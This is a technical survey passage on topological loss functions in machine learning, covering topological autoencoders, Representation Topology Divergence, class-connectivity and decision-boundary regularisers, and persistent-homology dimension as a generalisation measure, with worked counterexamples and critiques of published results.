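Researchers have mostly tested topological losses on narrow layers, especially the middle layer of an autoencoder, which often has only two units. The encoder $g$ maps an input $x$ to a short code $z=g(x)$, the decoder $h$ reconstructs the input from the code, and training reduces the reconstruction error $\lVert x-h(g(x))\rVert^2$. A flexible decoder can reconstruct inputs from their codes as long as the codes are distinct, so the encoder can split a cluster in two or place unrelated inputs side by side. A topological term penalises these distortions by comparing the topology of the codes with that of the inputs.

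### Two spanning trees

Moor, Horn and colleagues (2020), in *Topological Autoencoders*, compute two minimum spanning trees at every training step. $T_X$ connects the inputs of the current batch, and $T_Z$ connects their codes. The loss compares the length of each tree edge in the two spaces:

$$L_{\text{topo}}=\tfrac12\sum_{(u,v)\in T_X}\big(\lVert z_u-z_v\rVert-\lVert x_u-x_v\rVert\big)^2+\tfrac12\sum_{(u,v)\in T_Z}\big(\lVert z_u-z_v\rVert-\lVert x_u-x_v\rVert\big)^2 .$$

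The sum over $T_X$ keeps the codes of neighbouring inputs at the right distance, and the sum over $T_Z$ penalises codes that are too close together. For instance, when the four-point chain folds so that D's code lands on A's, the sum over $T_X$ stays at zero, but DA joins $T_Z$ and adds $\tfrac12\cdot4.5^2\approx10.1$ to the loss.

Each edge acts like a spring whose rest length is the distance between the inputs. Its contribution to the gradient at $z_u$ is

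$$\big(\lVert z_u-z_v\rVert-\lVert x_u-x_v\rVert\big)\,\frac{z_u-z_v}{\lVert z_u-z_v\rVert},$$

and an edge that belongs to both trees counts twice. The inputs are fixed, so only the encoder's weights respond.

Moor and colleagues considered two simpler designs. The first compares the two $H_0$ diagrams directly, but this would ignore which input has which code. The second uses only the edges that the trees share, but this would give almost no gradient at the start, because a randomly arranged set of codes shares fewer than two tree edges with the inputs on average, whatever the batch size (Moor and colleagues put the number at one). They also tried adding the critical edges of loops, but in preliminary experiments this only increased the running time.

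### Results on spheres and images

Moor and colleagues compressed four datasets to two dimensions. Spheres is an artificial dataset of ten spheres of radius 5 in 101-dimensional space, inside a sphere of radius 25 that holds half of the points. The others are MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Batches had between 16 and 128 inputs. The main measure is the divergence between estimates of the density around each point before and after compression (lower is better). They also used this measure on validation data to choose each method's settings.

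| Data | Density: plain autoencoder | Density: topological | Density: best other method | Reconstruction: plain | Reconstruction: topological |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres | 0.746 | 0.326 | 0.420 (Isomap) | 0.816 | 0.868 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.068 | 0.054 | 0.052 (PCA) | 0.102 | 0.121 |
| MNIST | 0.155 | 0.110 | 0.133 (t-SNE) | 0.137 | 0.139 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.035 | 0.019 | 0.020 (PCA) | 0.140 | 0.140 |

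Principal component analysis (PCA) projects the data onto the plane in which they vary most. Isomap preserves distances along a graph of neighbours, and t-SNE is designed to keep near neighbours together. The topological loss clearly improves on the plain autoencoder, but PCA does about as well as the topological loss on two of the three image datasets. Moor and colleagues' conclusion that the loss does not harm reconstruction holds for MNIST and CIFAR-10, but not for Fashion-MNIST, where the error rises by 18%.

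The improvement in topology itself is smaller. On Spheres, one Wasserstein distance between the persistence diagrams of inputs and codes fell from 3.99 for the plain autoencoder to 3.73. The bottleneck distance fell from 0.154 to 0.152, a drop smaller than the standard deviation across subsamples.

Only the topological autoencoder placed the points of the large sphere around those of the small ones. $H_0$ does not record nesting, since side-by-side groups can have the same diagram as nested groups, so the explanation must be in the distances. Points on the large sphere are typically about 35 from each other but only about 27 from points on the small ones. The tree $T_X$ therefore attaches most outer points directly to inner ones, and the sum over $T_Z$ pushes outer codes apart whenever they crowd together.

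### What a batch reveals about the whole dataset

The trees describe one batch at a time. To justify this, Moor and colleagues bound the difference between the diagram of a batch $X^{(m)}$ and that of the full dataset $X$. By the stability theorem,

$$d_b\le 2\,d_H(X,X^{(m)}),$$

where the Hausdorff distance $d_H$ is here the largest distance from any data point to its nearest point in the batch. If the diagrams differ by more than $\varepsilon$, then $d_H$ must exceed $\varepsilon/2$, and so

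$$P(d_b>\varepsilon)\le P\big(d_H(X,X^{(m)})>\varepsilon/2\big).$$

The theorem in the paper has $2\varepsilon$ where it should have $\varepsilon/2$, although its proof ends with the correct inequality. The points 0, 1 and 2 give a counterexample to the printed version, with batches of two and $\varepsilon=0.9$. One batch in three is $\{0,2\}$. Its finite component dies at 2, while those of the full set die at 1, so the bottleneck distance is 1. The left side of the inequality, the probability that this distance exceeds $\varepsilon$, is therefore $1/3$. The right side, the probability that $d_H$ exceeds $2\varepsilon=1.8$, is zero because no point is ever more than 1 from the batch.

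The corrected bound is weak in high dimensions. Two $H_0$ diagrams never differ by more than half the largest finite death, because every finite point can be matched to the diagonal. The bound is therefore informative only if every data point lies within a quarter of that death value from its nearest batch point. On Spheres, Moor and colleagues used batches of 28. A typical point on the large sphere is then about 26 from its nearest batch point, so the bound exceeds 50, although the diagrams cannot differ by more than about 14. The batches may still work well in practice, but the theorem does not explain why.

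### What zero loss guarantees

Moor and colleagues warned that the two diagrams might differ even when the loss is zero, and left the question for later. A short argument settles it. Write $|T|_X$ for the total length of a tree $T$ measured between inputs, and $|T|_Z$ for its length measured between codes. At zero loss, every edge of either tree has the same length in both spaces. Each tree is also the shortest in its own space, so

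$$|T_Z|_Z\le|T_X|_Z=|T_X|_X\le|T_Z|_X=|T_Z|_Z .$$

The two ends are equal, so all the terms between them are equal as well. $T_X$ is therefore a minimum spanning tree of both the inputs and the codes, with the same edge lengths in each, so the $H_0$ diagrams are the same.

In *Topological Autoencoders++*, Clémot, Digne and Tierny (2025) prove the stronger result that the squared Wasserstein distance $W_2^2$ between the $H_0$ diagrams is at most $2L_{\text{topo}}$, so a small loss also guarantees similar diagrams. If no two distances are equal, zero loss also makes the minimum spanning trees identical.

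The topological loss gives no such guarantee for loops. Suppose the encoder places the codes of the four points on a line, at A = 0, B = 3, C = 7 and D = 10.041. AB, BC and CD keep their lengths and form the shortest tree in both spaces, so the topological loss is zero, but DA grows from 4.5 to 10.041 and the loop disappears. Because the four codes are still distinct, a decoder can rebuild the inputs perfectly, so this arrangement minimises the entire training loss. Any spanning tree can be laid out in the plane with its edge lengths intact, as Clémot and colleagues note. Two-dimensional codes can therefore always reach zero topological loss, however many loops have to be cut open.

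### Representation Topology Divergence

The topological autoencoder's loss is also discontinuous. Let the codes of A, B and C equal the inputs, and let D's code move down from $(0,4.5)$ past $(0,4)$. At that height, DA becomes shorter than BC and replaces it in $T_Z$. The inputs A and D are 4.5 apart, so the loss jumps from 0.002 to 0.127. The loss is not locally Lipschitz there, so the convergence theorem for gradient descent does not apply. *Learning Topology-Preserving Data Representations* (2023) points out this discontinuity and uses a different loss, Representation Topology Divergence (RTD).

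RTD was first a tool for comparing two networks' activations for the same inputs. In an autoencoder, it compares inputs with codes. Each pair of points has two distances, $d_X$ between the inputs and $d_Z$ between the codes, and the method also takes the smaller of the two:

$$d_{\min}(u,v)=\min\{d_X(u,v),\,d_Z(u,v)\}.$$

At any scale, the Vietoris–Rips complex built with $d_X$ is part of the one built with $d_{\min}$. If two clusters are separate in the smaller complex and joined in the larger, the codes have brought them together too early. RTD records the range of scales over which each discrepancy of this kind lasts, and adds up the lengths of the ranges. Discrepancies come in degrees:

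- Degree 1 covers components that $d_X$ keeps apart and $d_{\min}$ joins, and loops that exist under $d_{\min}$ but not under $d_X$.
- Degree 2 covers loops that exist under $d_X$ but that $d_{\min}$ fills in, and cavities that exist only under $d_{\min}$.

This comparison starts from $d_X$. Starting from $d_Z$ gives a different number, so the final measure averages the two, as *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes. When comparing networks, the measure uses ten random subsets of 500 points by default.

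For components alone, the total is the length of the minimum spanning tree under $d_X$ minus its length under $d_{\min}$. When D's code lands on A's in the folded chain, the length is 10.041 under $d_X$ and 6.041 under $d_{\min}$, so the divergence is 4. These lengths change continuously as the codes move, so the jump disappears.

Every distance on the line is at least as large as in the original figure, so $d_{\min}=d_X$. In the direction that starts from $d_Z$, the loop exists under $d_{\min}$ at scales between 4.5 and 5 but not under $d_Z$. The degree-1 RTD is therefore 0.5 in that direction and 0.25 averaged over both directions, so RTD detects the lost loop.

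If RTD is zero in every degree and in both directions, the diagrams agree and their features involve corresponding points. Most of the experiments in *Learning Topology-Preserving Data Representations* minimised only degree 1, which does not guarantee this. For example, if the four-point figure is folded along AC until B and D are 4.25 apart, the resulting three-dimensional data have no loop, because BD now enters before DA and the triangles BCD and ABD leave no hole. If the encoder then flattens the figure, the codes have the original loop from 4.5 to 5. RTD in degree 1 is zero in both directions, and only RTD in degree 2 reflects the spurious loop.

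*RTD-Lite* (2025) keeps only the connected components and computes them from spanning trees. It trains much faster than the full divergence and, unlike the RTD autoencoder, does not need an initial phase of training on reconstruction alone. On Spheres it preserved structure slightly less well than the RTD autoencoder and the topological autoencoder. On the line its loss is zero, so, like the topological autoencoder, it does not detect the lost loop. *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity* (2026) replaces the average of two directions with a single symmetric divergence. It states that dramatically better embeddings are not expected, because all members of the family rest on similar principles.

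### Keeping the loops

Clémot and colleagues show that adding the edges that set the births and deaths of loops to both sums of the topological autoencoder's loss is not enough to protect the loops. Their counterexample is a slightly deformed hexagon with sides of length 1 and a copy with one corner turned out of the plane. The loop dies at 1.819 in the flat version and at 1.732 in the other. The extended loss is still zero, because every edge that sets a birth or death in either version has the same length in both. Turning the corner shortens two other diagonals, so a different triangle fills the loop earlier.

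Their remedy, cascade distortion, also uses the patch of triangles that the persistence algorithm assembles to fill a loop when pairing it with the triangle that ends it. Cascade distortion preserves the length of every edge in that patch, and so the shape of the loop as well as its birth and death. It still compares the critical edges of the codes with the corresponding input distances, which is meant to remove loops that the data lack. The method, TopoAE++, also includes a fast algorithm for persistence diagrams in the plane.

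On three real or simulated datasets with one prominent loop each, the Wasserstein distance between the $H_1$ diagrams of data and codes was on average 48% lower with cascade distortion than with the obvious extension. Clémot and colleagues neither proved that a small cascade distortion implies similar $H_1$ diagrams nor found a counterexample.

The folded sheet is a counterexample. The data have no loop, so the loss on the input side involves only the spanning tree. On the code side, it compares the lengths of AB, BC, CD, DA and AC, which do not change when the sheet is flattened. The loss is therefore zero, even though the codes have a loop that the data do not.

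The table gives each loss for the loop straightened into a line and for the folded sheet laid flat. Its last row sums the squared errors of all six distances.

| Loss | Loop straightened | Sheet flattened |
|---|---|---|
| Topological autoencoder | 0 | 0 |
| RTD-Lite | 0 | 0 |
| RTD, degree 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| RTD, degrees 1 and 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Cascade distortion | 34.7 | 0 |
| All distances | 37.4 | 1.3 |

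### Are plain distances enough?

A loss on all pairwise distances detects both failures, which raises the question of whether selecting edges by topology is worthwhile. Preserving every distance would also preserve the topology, but compression to two dimensions normally makes this impossible, and the two approaches then preserve different properties of the data. Multidimensional scaling (MDS) is the classic method for keeping all distances close to their original values. Clémot and colleagues compared it with several topological methods, including one that adds the Wasserstein distance between $H_1$ diagrams to the topological autoencoder's loss. The table gives this Wasserstein distance after compression to the plane (lower is better).

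| Data | MDS | Topological autoencoder | With added diagram loss | TopoAE++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images of a rotating toy duck | 10 | 7.5 | 0.091 | 0.016 |
| Motion capture of a runner | 1,900 | 1,200 | 9.4 | 12 |
| Simulated cell cycle | 3,100 | 1,800 | 640 | 860 |

Clémot and colleagues ran each topological autoencoder ten times and kept the run with the best value of this same measure, which biases the comparison in favour of these methods. On the first two datasets, the gap is far too large to be explained by this selection. Methods that include loops preserve them much better than MDS but distort distances more. On the duck images, TopoAE++ has about nine times the distance error of MDS. The loop of duck images is folded up in its original space, and unfolding it requires stretching.

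The added diagram loss usually gives the lowest distance between $H_1$ diagrams, but often by forming loops from the wrong points. On a twisted ellipse, it produced a new loop with the correct birth and death, while the original ellipse crossed itself in the embedding. A low distance between diagrams is therefore weak evidence that an embedding shows the structure of the data.

The case for selecting edges by $H_0$ alone is much less clear. Clémot and colleagues also report the distance between $H_0$ diagrams, which the topological autoencoder is designed to keep small. MDS did better than the topological autoencoder on three of their seven datasets, worse on three, and the same on one. (They had selected the autoencoder runs by $H_1$, which may have worsened its results on this measure.) In *Learning Topology-Preserving Data Representations*, PCA preserved distances better than the RTD autoencoder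 but did worse on $H_0$.

MDS and PCA also differ from an autoencoder in ways unrelated to the loss. Replacing the selected edges with random ones would be a cleaner test, but neither Moor and colleagues nor Clémot and colleagues tried it. Much of the topological autoencoder's advantage over a plain one could therefore come from preserving some distances, regardless of which ones.

### Imposing a structure

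Some methods give the codes a structure that does not come from the inputs. An early example is *Connectivity-Optimized Representation Learning via Persistent Homology*, whose loss pulls every $H_0$ death towards a chosen scale $\eta$. Moor and colleagues describe its purpose as one-class learning, which means deciding whether a new input belongs to a class from examples of that class alone. If the spacing of the codes is known, the number of training codes within $\eta$ of a new code is a meaningful score.

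The scale $\eta$ holds within each batch but not across the dataset. One batch might have codes at 0, $\eta$ and $2\eta$, and another at $0.5\eta$ and $1.5\eta$. Each batch has the required spacing, but the combined codes are $\eta/2$ apart. The codes for the full dataset are therefore spaced more closely than $\eta$. This improves the score because a typical member of the class then has several neighbours within $\eta$.

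Heiter and colleagues add a topological loss to the loss of an ordinary embedding method such as PCA to impose a shape that the user expects, mainly to deal with noise. For example, with 100 points on a circle of radius 1 and Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.25 in every dimension, the circle shows up less clearly in the PCA embedding as the number of dimensions grows. Diffeomorphic gradients can also push the codes of an already trained model towards a chosen shape.

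One application of the method used gene-expression data from dividing cells. Cells repeatedly grow, copy their DNA, prepare to divide and divide, so cells measured at different moments should form a loop. In the PCA plane, an automatic procedure found only a spurious loop and assigned most cells to a single edge of it. Adjusting the projection with a loss that rewards a loop made the order of cells around the loop match their known stages better. The expected shape has independent support from biology, and the stage labels provide a check that does not depend on the loss.

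Without such support, the same method can find a circle in pure noise. With 100 points of the same noise in 900 dimensions, and no circle, there are far more dimensions than points, so a linear projection can place the points almost anywhere. A short calculation with random matrices shows that projecting them onto a suitable plane puts them on a near-perfect circle of radius about 1, in any chosen order. This is as large as the real circle in the example by Heiter and colleagues. Choosing that plane instead of the PCA plane raises the reconstruction error by less than 2%, so the embedding loss does little to prevent the false circle. The loss is an even weaker constraint on embeddings that can move each point freely, without a projection.

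The remedy is to fit the projection on some of the data and apply it to the rest. If the circle is real, new points fall around it with a scatter of about 0.25. New points from noise form a blob around the centre with the same scatter, even if the points used to fit the projection seemed to form a perfect circle.

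## Topological regularisers for classifiers

Researchers usually add a topological penalty to a classifier to improve generalisation, which means making fewer errors on inputs outside the training set. A large network can fit a small training set perfectly and still misclassify many new inputs. Researchers have tried to prevent this by penalising the topology of the hidden activations, the decision boundary, or the path the weights take during training.

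Measuring a classifier's hidden activations, decision boundary or training trajectory reveals little about the other two. Rescaling the last hidden layer and adjusting the next layer's weights to compensate changes every $H_0$ death but not the decision boundary. Changing only the final layer's bias moves the boundary but does not change the hidden activations. Two training runs can also reach the same final weights by different trajectories, and so have the same activations and boundary. An experiment therefore has to measure both objects to show that a penalty on one simplifies the other.

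### Keeping each class connected

Hofer, Graf and colleagues (2020), in *Topologically Densified Distributions*, worked on image classifiers with only a few hundred labelled examples. They divide the network into a feature extractor, which computes the activations of the last hidden layer, and a linear classifier, which assigns each region of activation space to a class. If less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of each class falls outside its correct region, the error rate is at most $K\varepsilon$, where $K$ is the number of classes. (The factor $K$ is needed only if inputs from different classes can have the same activation.)

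A network that fits its training set already puts the training activations in the correct regions, so Hofer and colleagues want new inputs of the same class to land near them. They call a set of activations $\beta$-connected if all its finite $H_0$ deaths are below $\beta$, meaning every edge of its minimum spanning tree is shorter than $\beta$. Such a set can still be a long chain. Requiring small random samples to be $\beta$-connected is much stricter, because a few points scattered over a large region usually leave gaps of at least $\beta$. For example, if a class is spread evenly along a line of length $5\beta$, a random sample of 16 activations is $\beta$-connected 61% of the time. On a line of length $10\beta$, this falls to 0.5%.

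The theorem makes this precise. Let $M$ be a region that contains a share $p$ of the class, and let $q$ be the share within distance $\beta$ of $M$, including $M$ itself. Draw $b$ activations at random. If at least one lands in $M$, at least one lands further than $\beta$ from $M$, and none lands in between, the sample has a gap of at least $\beta$ and is not $\beta$-connected. If samples are $\beta$-connected with probability at least $c$, this event can have a probability of at most $1-c$, so

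$$(p+1-q)^b-p^b-(1-q)^b\le 1-c.$$

With $b=16$, $p=0.1$ and $c=0.9$, the inequality requires $q$ to be at least 0.22, and raising $c$ to 0.99 increases this minimum to 0.34. The mass around $M$ therefore grows as connectivity becomes more reliable. The general theorem also covers distances of $2\beta$, $3\beta$ and so on.

More mass near the training activations reduces errors only if three premises hold:

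1. Random samples from the whole class, not just from its training examples, are usually $\beta$-connected.
2. The region around the training activations contains an appreciable share of the class. For $b=16$ and $c=0.9$, the theorem guarantees nothing if this share is below about 0.7%.
3. The enlarged region stays on the correct side of the decision boundary.

Hofer and colleagues discuss the last two as limitations. The first is an empirical matter because training can control only the training examples. They measured $H_0$ deaths on test images and found that these followed the training values, with a small offset and more variation. In a rough check, mass concentration was stronger in a network trained on 1,000 images than in one trained on 500, as expected if connectivity transfers better with more data.

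### From the theorem to a loss

An ordinary batch contains only a few images of each class. Hofer and colleagues instead build each batch of 128 from eight sub-batches, each with 16 images of a single class. For each sub-batch they add $\sum_i|d_i-\beta|$ to the loss, the uniform-scale loss that earlier work had used for autoencoders. The theorem would justify penalising only the deaths above $\beta$, but penalising deaths on both sides of $\beta$ worked better in practice. They had no formal explanation for this but suspected that penalising both sides preserves useful variation in the gradients.

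Because this loss is applied to many random sub-batches, it constrains much more than connectivity. If a class has 100 training images and the loss is zero on every possible sub-batch, then no two activations are closer than $\beta$, and each is exactly $\beta$ away from at least 85 of the other 99. Otherwise at least 15 activations would be further away, and the spanning tree of a sub-batch made up of that activation and those 15 would have an edge longer than $\beta$. The loss is also zero if all 100 activations are exactly $\beta$ apart, which is possible in the layer's 128 dimensions. Real training does not reach zero loss, but the calculation suggests an obvious baseline that Hofer and colleagues did not test, which is to penalise the difference between every same-class distance and $\beta$ without using a spanning tree.

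### Results with few labels

The table gives their test errors in per cent, averaged over ten runs. The number after each dataset is the number of training images.

| Method | MNIST 250 | SVHN 250 | CIFAR-10 500 | CIFAR-10 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 7.1 ± 1.0 | 30.1 ± 2.9 | 39.4 ± 1.5 | 29.5 ± 0.8 |
| Covariance penalty | 6.5 ± 1.1 | 28.9 ± 2.2 | 38.2 ± 1.5 | 29.0 ± 0.6 |
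| Variance penalty | 6.1 ± 0.5 | 28.2 ± 2.4 | 38.6 ± 1.4 | 29.3 ± 0.7 |
| Variance penalty within classes | 6.2 ± 0.8 | 28.4 ± 2.5 | 38.5 ± 1.6 | 29.0 ± 0.7 |
| Sub-batches without penalty | 7.1 ± 0.5 | 27.5 ± 2.6 | 38.3 ± 3.0 | 28.9 ± 0.4 |
| Connectivity, cross-validated β | 5.9 ± 0.3 | 23.3 ± 1.1 | 36.8 ± 0.3 | 28.8 ± 0.3 |

All these runs included weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights, so any gain is in addition to what weight decay provides. Weight decay does less than usual here because the networks use batch normalisation, which cancels the effect of weight size in most layers. The comparison favours the other methods, because their errors are the lowest that any setting in a large grid achieved on the test set, whereas Hofer and colleagues chose $\beta$ on a validation set. However, that validation set was as large as the training set, so choosing $\beta$ this way requires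 twice as many labels.

Sub-batches without the penalty are the most informative baseline, because they isolate the effect of the topological term. The term lowers the error by 4.2 percentage points on SVHN and by 0.1 on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 images, where the difference is well within the variation between runs. The method therefore helped most when labels were scarcest, and these results provide no evidence that it would help with a full training set. The variance penalties used ordinary batches. Since sub-batches alone had a lower error on SVHN than any of these penalties, a fairer test would have combined the variance penalties with sub-batches.

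### Separating classes as well

The third premise, that each class stays clear of the boundary, is the one that Muyi Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Topological Regularization for Representation Learning via Persistent Homology*, tried to remove. They consider two classes at a time and require samples from each to be $\beta$-connected, and the two samples to merge only at a scale above $\gamma$, where $\gamma>2\beta$. Suppose that random pairs of samples meet this condition with probability at least $c$. Take any ball of radius at most $\gamma/2$, and let it contain a share $q$ of the first class and $s$ of the second. If both samples have a point in the ball, they merge by $\gamma$, so

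$$\big(1-(1-q)^b\big)\big(1-(1-s)^b\big)\le 1-c.$$

With $b=16$, $c=0.95$ and $q=0.2$, at most 0.33% of the second class can be in the ball. This separates the classes strongly, but does not ensure that a linear classifier can separate them. For example, a ring of activations around a compact clump can satisfy the condition, but no straight line separates the two. The ordinary classification loss still has to rule out such arrangements.

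The regulariser modifies the plain Vietoris–Rips filtration, in which every component is born at 0. It delays each activation by an amount that depends on whether the activation is closer to the first class or the second, so births also carry information about the classes. One term of the loss pulls the births in each class towards a set value, a second imposes a margin between the classes, and a third pulls the persistence of components towards a set value. The calculation uses only the ten most important units for each class, reselected every epoch.

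Muyi Chen and colleagues report errors of 4.3%, 22.9%, 35.2% and 27.4% on the same four tasks, in the order of the table. These are lower than the connectivity results except on SVHN, where the 2020 method with its best $\beta$ reached 22.5%. The work is the closest thing to a replication of the 2020 result, but it is a weak one because its figures for all the other methods, including the standard deviations, are identical to those Hofer and colleagues published. The comparison also does not show how much of the gain comes from the margin term and how much from selecting ten units.

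Neither group compared its method with a contrastive loss, which pulls activations of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. This omission is serious for the 2023 method, whose stated purpose is almost the same. Neither group used more than 1,000 labelled images.

### Activation maps and neurons

Other penalties on hidden activations do not treat each input as a point. In dense prediction, a network produces a value for every pixel, such as the distance to the nearest surface or the type of object. The topology of this output is easy to interpret. For example, an image of three separate objects should have three components. *A Topological Loss Function for Deep-Learning based Image Segmentation using Persistent Homology* (2019), which is about outlining objects in images, applies its penalty directly to this output.

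Fu and Nelson (2021), in *Topological Regularization for Dense Prediction*, found that the topology of the output can also appear in the internal activations of trained networks. They therefore moved the penalty to an internal layer, which reduced the computation required, and reported faster or better convergence and improved test results on several problems and architectures. Their penalty applies to the components or peaks within one image's activation map, whereas the connectivity penalty applies to distances between the activations of many images. A layer could therefore have simple maps for every image while its classes remained badly mixed.

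The penalties on class connectivity compare a layer's activations across inputs. *Decorrelating neurons using persistence* (Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera, 2023) describes a penalty that compares neurons instead. The method builds a minimum spanning tree over the neurons, with strongly correlated neurons close together, and uses its edges to reduce high correlations. Networks trained this way were more accurate than networks trained to reduce all correlations between neurons. Most work on topological losses lacks this kind of control. The result shows that penalising selected pairs can be better than penalising every pair, but not that a spanning tree is the best way to select them.

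### Decision boundaries

Chao Chen, Ni and colleagues (2018), in *A Topological Regularizer for Classifiers via Persistent Homology*, penalised the boundary between classes. With two classes, the sign of the classifier's score $f(x)$ gives the predicted class, and the boundary is the set where $f(x)=0$. A classifier that fits a few mislabelled examples may surround them with a small closed loop of boundary, creating an island of one class inside the other. Smoothing the whole boundary would remove the island but might also flatten bends that the data support.

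Chao Chen and colleagues rank each component of the boundary by its robustness, the smallest change in $f$ that would remove it. Imagine $f$ as a landscape in which the island is a basin below sea level. There are two ways to remove it: raise the bottom of the basin to sea level, or lower the nearest pass until the basin joins another low region. In one of their examples, the bottom is at −0.55 and the pass at 0.21, so the robustness is 0.21. Another island of similar size has a robustness of 0.83, because it would take a much larger change to remove. The penalty is

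$$L_{\text{topo}}=\sum_c\rho(c)^2,$$

where $\rho(c)$ is the robustness of component $c$ and the sum leaves out the most robust component. Persistent homology finds the basin and pass that belong together. The gradient then moves the score at whichever of them is closer to zero.

In two dimensions, the program evaluates $f$ on a grid of 300 × 300 points. Such a grid is impossible with many input features, so the program instead connects each training example to its three nearest neighbours and evaluates $f$ only at the training examples. The penalty can then detect only islands that contain training examples.

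The experiments used kernel logistic regression, a classifier based on similarities to the training examples, rather than a neural network. The datasets had between 106 and 1,092 examples. The main baseline was the same classifier with a conventional penalty on its size, which plays a similar role to weight decay. On six synthetic datasets, the baseline errors average 17.16% and the published average with the topological penalty is 16.92%, a gain of about 0.2 percentage points. The published baseline average is 21.63%, which doesn't match the six individual errors and would make the gain 4.7 points.

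The published average error with the penalty is also wrong for six standard datasets from a public repository. It should be 12.64%, not 11.80%, compared with 13.94% for the baseline. Most of this reduction comes from the smallest dataset, which has 106 examples. Its error fell from 19.10% to 12.62%, or about seven fewer errors. The average reduction on the other five is 0.3 percentage points. The reduction was larger on a dataset of 243 kidney cancer patients, from 31.38% to 26.81%. The results table has no standard deviations, so it is hard to tell whether any of these differences exceeds chance. In their 2026 survey, Carrière and colleagues say only that such a penalty is likely to reduce overfitting.

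### The path of the weights

In *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Birdal, Lou and colleagues (2021) applied persistent homology to the weights during training. Each training step produces a new weight vector, and they treated a sequence of these vectors as a point cloud. They estimated its persistent-homology dimension, which measures how the length of the minimum spanning tree grows with the number of points.

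If $n$ points fill a $d$-dimensional shape evenly, neighbouring points are roughly $n^{-1/d}$ apart. The tree has $n-1$ edges, so its total length grows roughly as $n^{1-1/d}$. The method draws random subsets of different sizes from the trajectory, computes the length of each tree, and plots the logarithm of the length against the logarithm of $n$. If the slope is $m$, the estimated dimension is

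$$\widehat{\dim}=\frac{1}{1-m}.$$

A slope of 0.5, for example, gives a dimension of 2. Multiplying all weights by a constant shifts the line but leaves its slope unchanged.

The theoretical reason to care about this number is a bound on the generalisation gap, the difference between the average loss on the training set and on new data. With probability at least $1-\zeta$, for a large enough number $n$ of training examples, the gap at every point on the trajectory is at most

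$$2B\sqrt{\frac{(\dim+1)\log^2(nL^2)+\log(7C/\zeta)}{n}}.$$

Here $B$ is the largest possible loss, $L$ limits how fast the loss changes with the weights, and $C$ measures how strongly the trajectory depends on the training data. Any finite set of points has dimension zero by definition, so an estimate from a few hundred weight vectors describes how the tree grows over that many points rather than the dimension in the theorem.

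Birdal and colleagues found that a lower estimated dimension usually went with a smaller generalisation gap, and used the estimate as a penalty. At each training step, they added the estimated dimension of the latest 50 weight vectors to the loss, holding all but the current vector fixed. On CIFAR-10, LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, reached higher test accuracy with the penalty at various learning rates. Over ten trials, the difference was statistically significant at every learning rate except 0.01, and it was largest where ordinary training worked badly.

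The penalty probably pulls the current weights towards recent ones, since this shortens the tree of the full window. This may simply steady a training run whose steps are too large. Comparing the penalty with weight decay or with averaging the recent weights would help test this explanation, but the experiment compared it only with training without the penalty. Birdal and colleagues presented the experiment as a proof of concept.

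They also described their theory as a first step towards justifying other topological regularisers, including the Topology Layer and the decision-boundary penalty. The bound does not support these regularisers, because it concerns the dimension of a path through weight space, and neither a connected activation cloud nor a simple decision boundary implies that this dimension is low.

### Does the dimension predict generalisation?

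In *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*, Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024) tested the link on a grid of six learning rates and six batch sizes. They measured distances between weight vectors both by Euclidean distance and by the difference in loss on the training examples. The table gives rank correlations with the generalisation gap, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order.

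| Network and data | Euclidean dimension | Loss-based dimension | Size of final weights | Learning rate ÷ batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 layers, house prices | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| 7 layers, MNIST | 0.78 | 0.88 | −0.97 | −0.98 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | −0.31 | −0.98 | −0.98 |

For the two image classifiers, the ratio of learning rate to batch size predicts the gap better than either dimension does, and it is known before training starts. This suggests that the learning rate affects both the trajectory's dimension and the gap, without the dimension and the gap affecting each other. Tan and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis at fixed batch sizes while controlling for the learning rate. On MNIST, 20 of 24 tests showed no remaining dependence between dimension and gap. On house prices, 20 of 24 showed some, but it often had the wrong sign. For the loss-based dimension,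 the partial correlation was significantly negative in seven of 12 cases, so a higher dimension went with a smaller gap.

They also made networks generalise badly on purpose by training them first on random labels and then on the correct ones. According to the theory, these networks should have higher dimensions. AlexNet on CIFAR-10 did, but a five-layer network on MNIST and a smaller convolutional network on CIFAR-10 had lower dimensions despite their larger generalisation gaps. In a further experiment with networks of different widths, neither dimension followed the gap. García-Redondo (2025) argues in her doctoral thesis, *Topological Invariants for Data*, that these results challenge the theory.

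They do not contradict the theorem, which gives only an upper limit on the gap. That limit also depends on how much information the trajectory contains about the training data, and Tan and colleagues suggest that this term may be the larger one in some of their experiments. In that case, the dimension can rise or fall without visibly affecting the gap.

Later work has mostly replaced the dimension with other measures of the trajectory. *Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms* (Andreeva, Dupuis and colleagues, 2024) uses sums of powers of the tree's edge lengths, and positive magnitude, which estimates how many distinct points a cloud has at a given scale. Both measures apply to finite trajectories and correlated better with the gap than the earlier dimensions did. *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025)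 found similar correlations in diffusion models, which generate images and other data by gradually removing noise. These results again support trajectory topology as a predictor, but correlations across training runs do not show that a penalty on the trajectory would improve generalisation.

The bounds with the newer measures still contain the information term. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, call it essentially intractable for the optimisers that people use in practice. They describe a 2026 result by Tuci and colleagues that replaces it with a stability constant, which limits how much the trajectory's losses can change when one training example changes. If this constant is $1/n$ and the loss lies between 0 and 1, the bound on the expected worst gap along the trajectory is

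$$n^{-1/3}\Big(4+2\,\mathbb E\sqrt{2\log(1+KE)}\Big),$$

where $E$ is the sum of edge lengths and $K$ depends on $n$ and on how fast the loss changes with the weights. For 50,000 training examples and $KE=10^6$, this is about 0.394. Halving $E$ lowers it only to 0.387, because $E$ appears inside a logarithm. Even where the bound holds, it therefore gives little reason to expect that shortening the trajectory's spanning tree would noticeably improve generalisation.

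## Topological losses in language-model training

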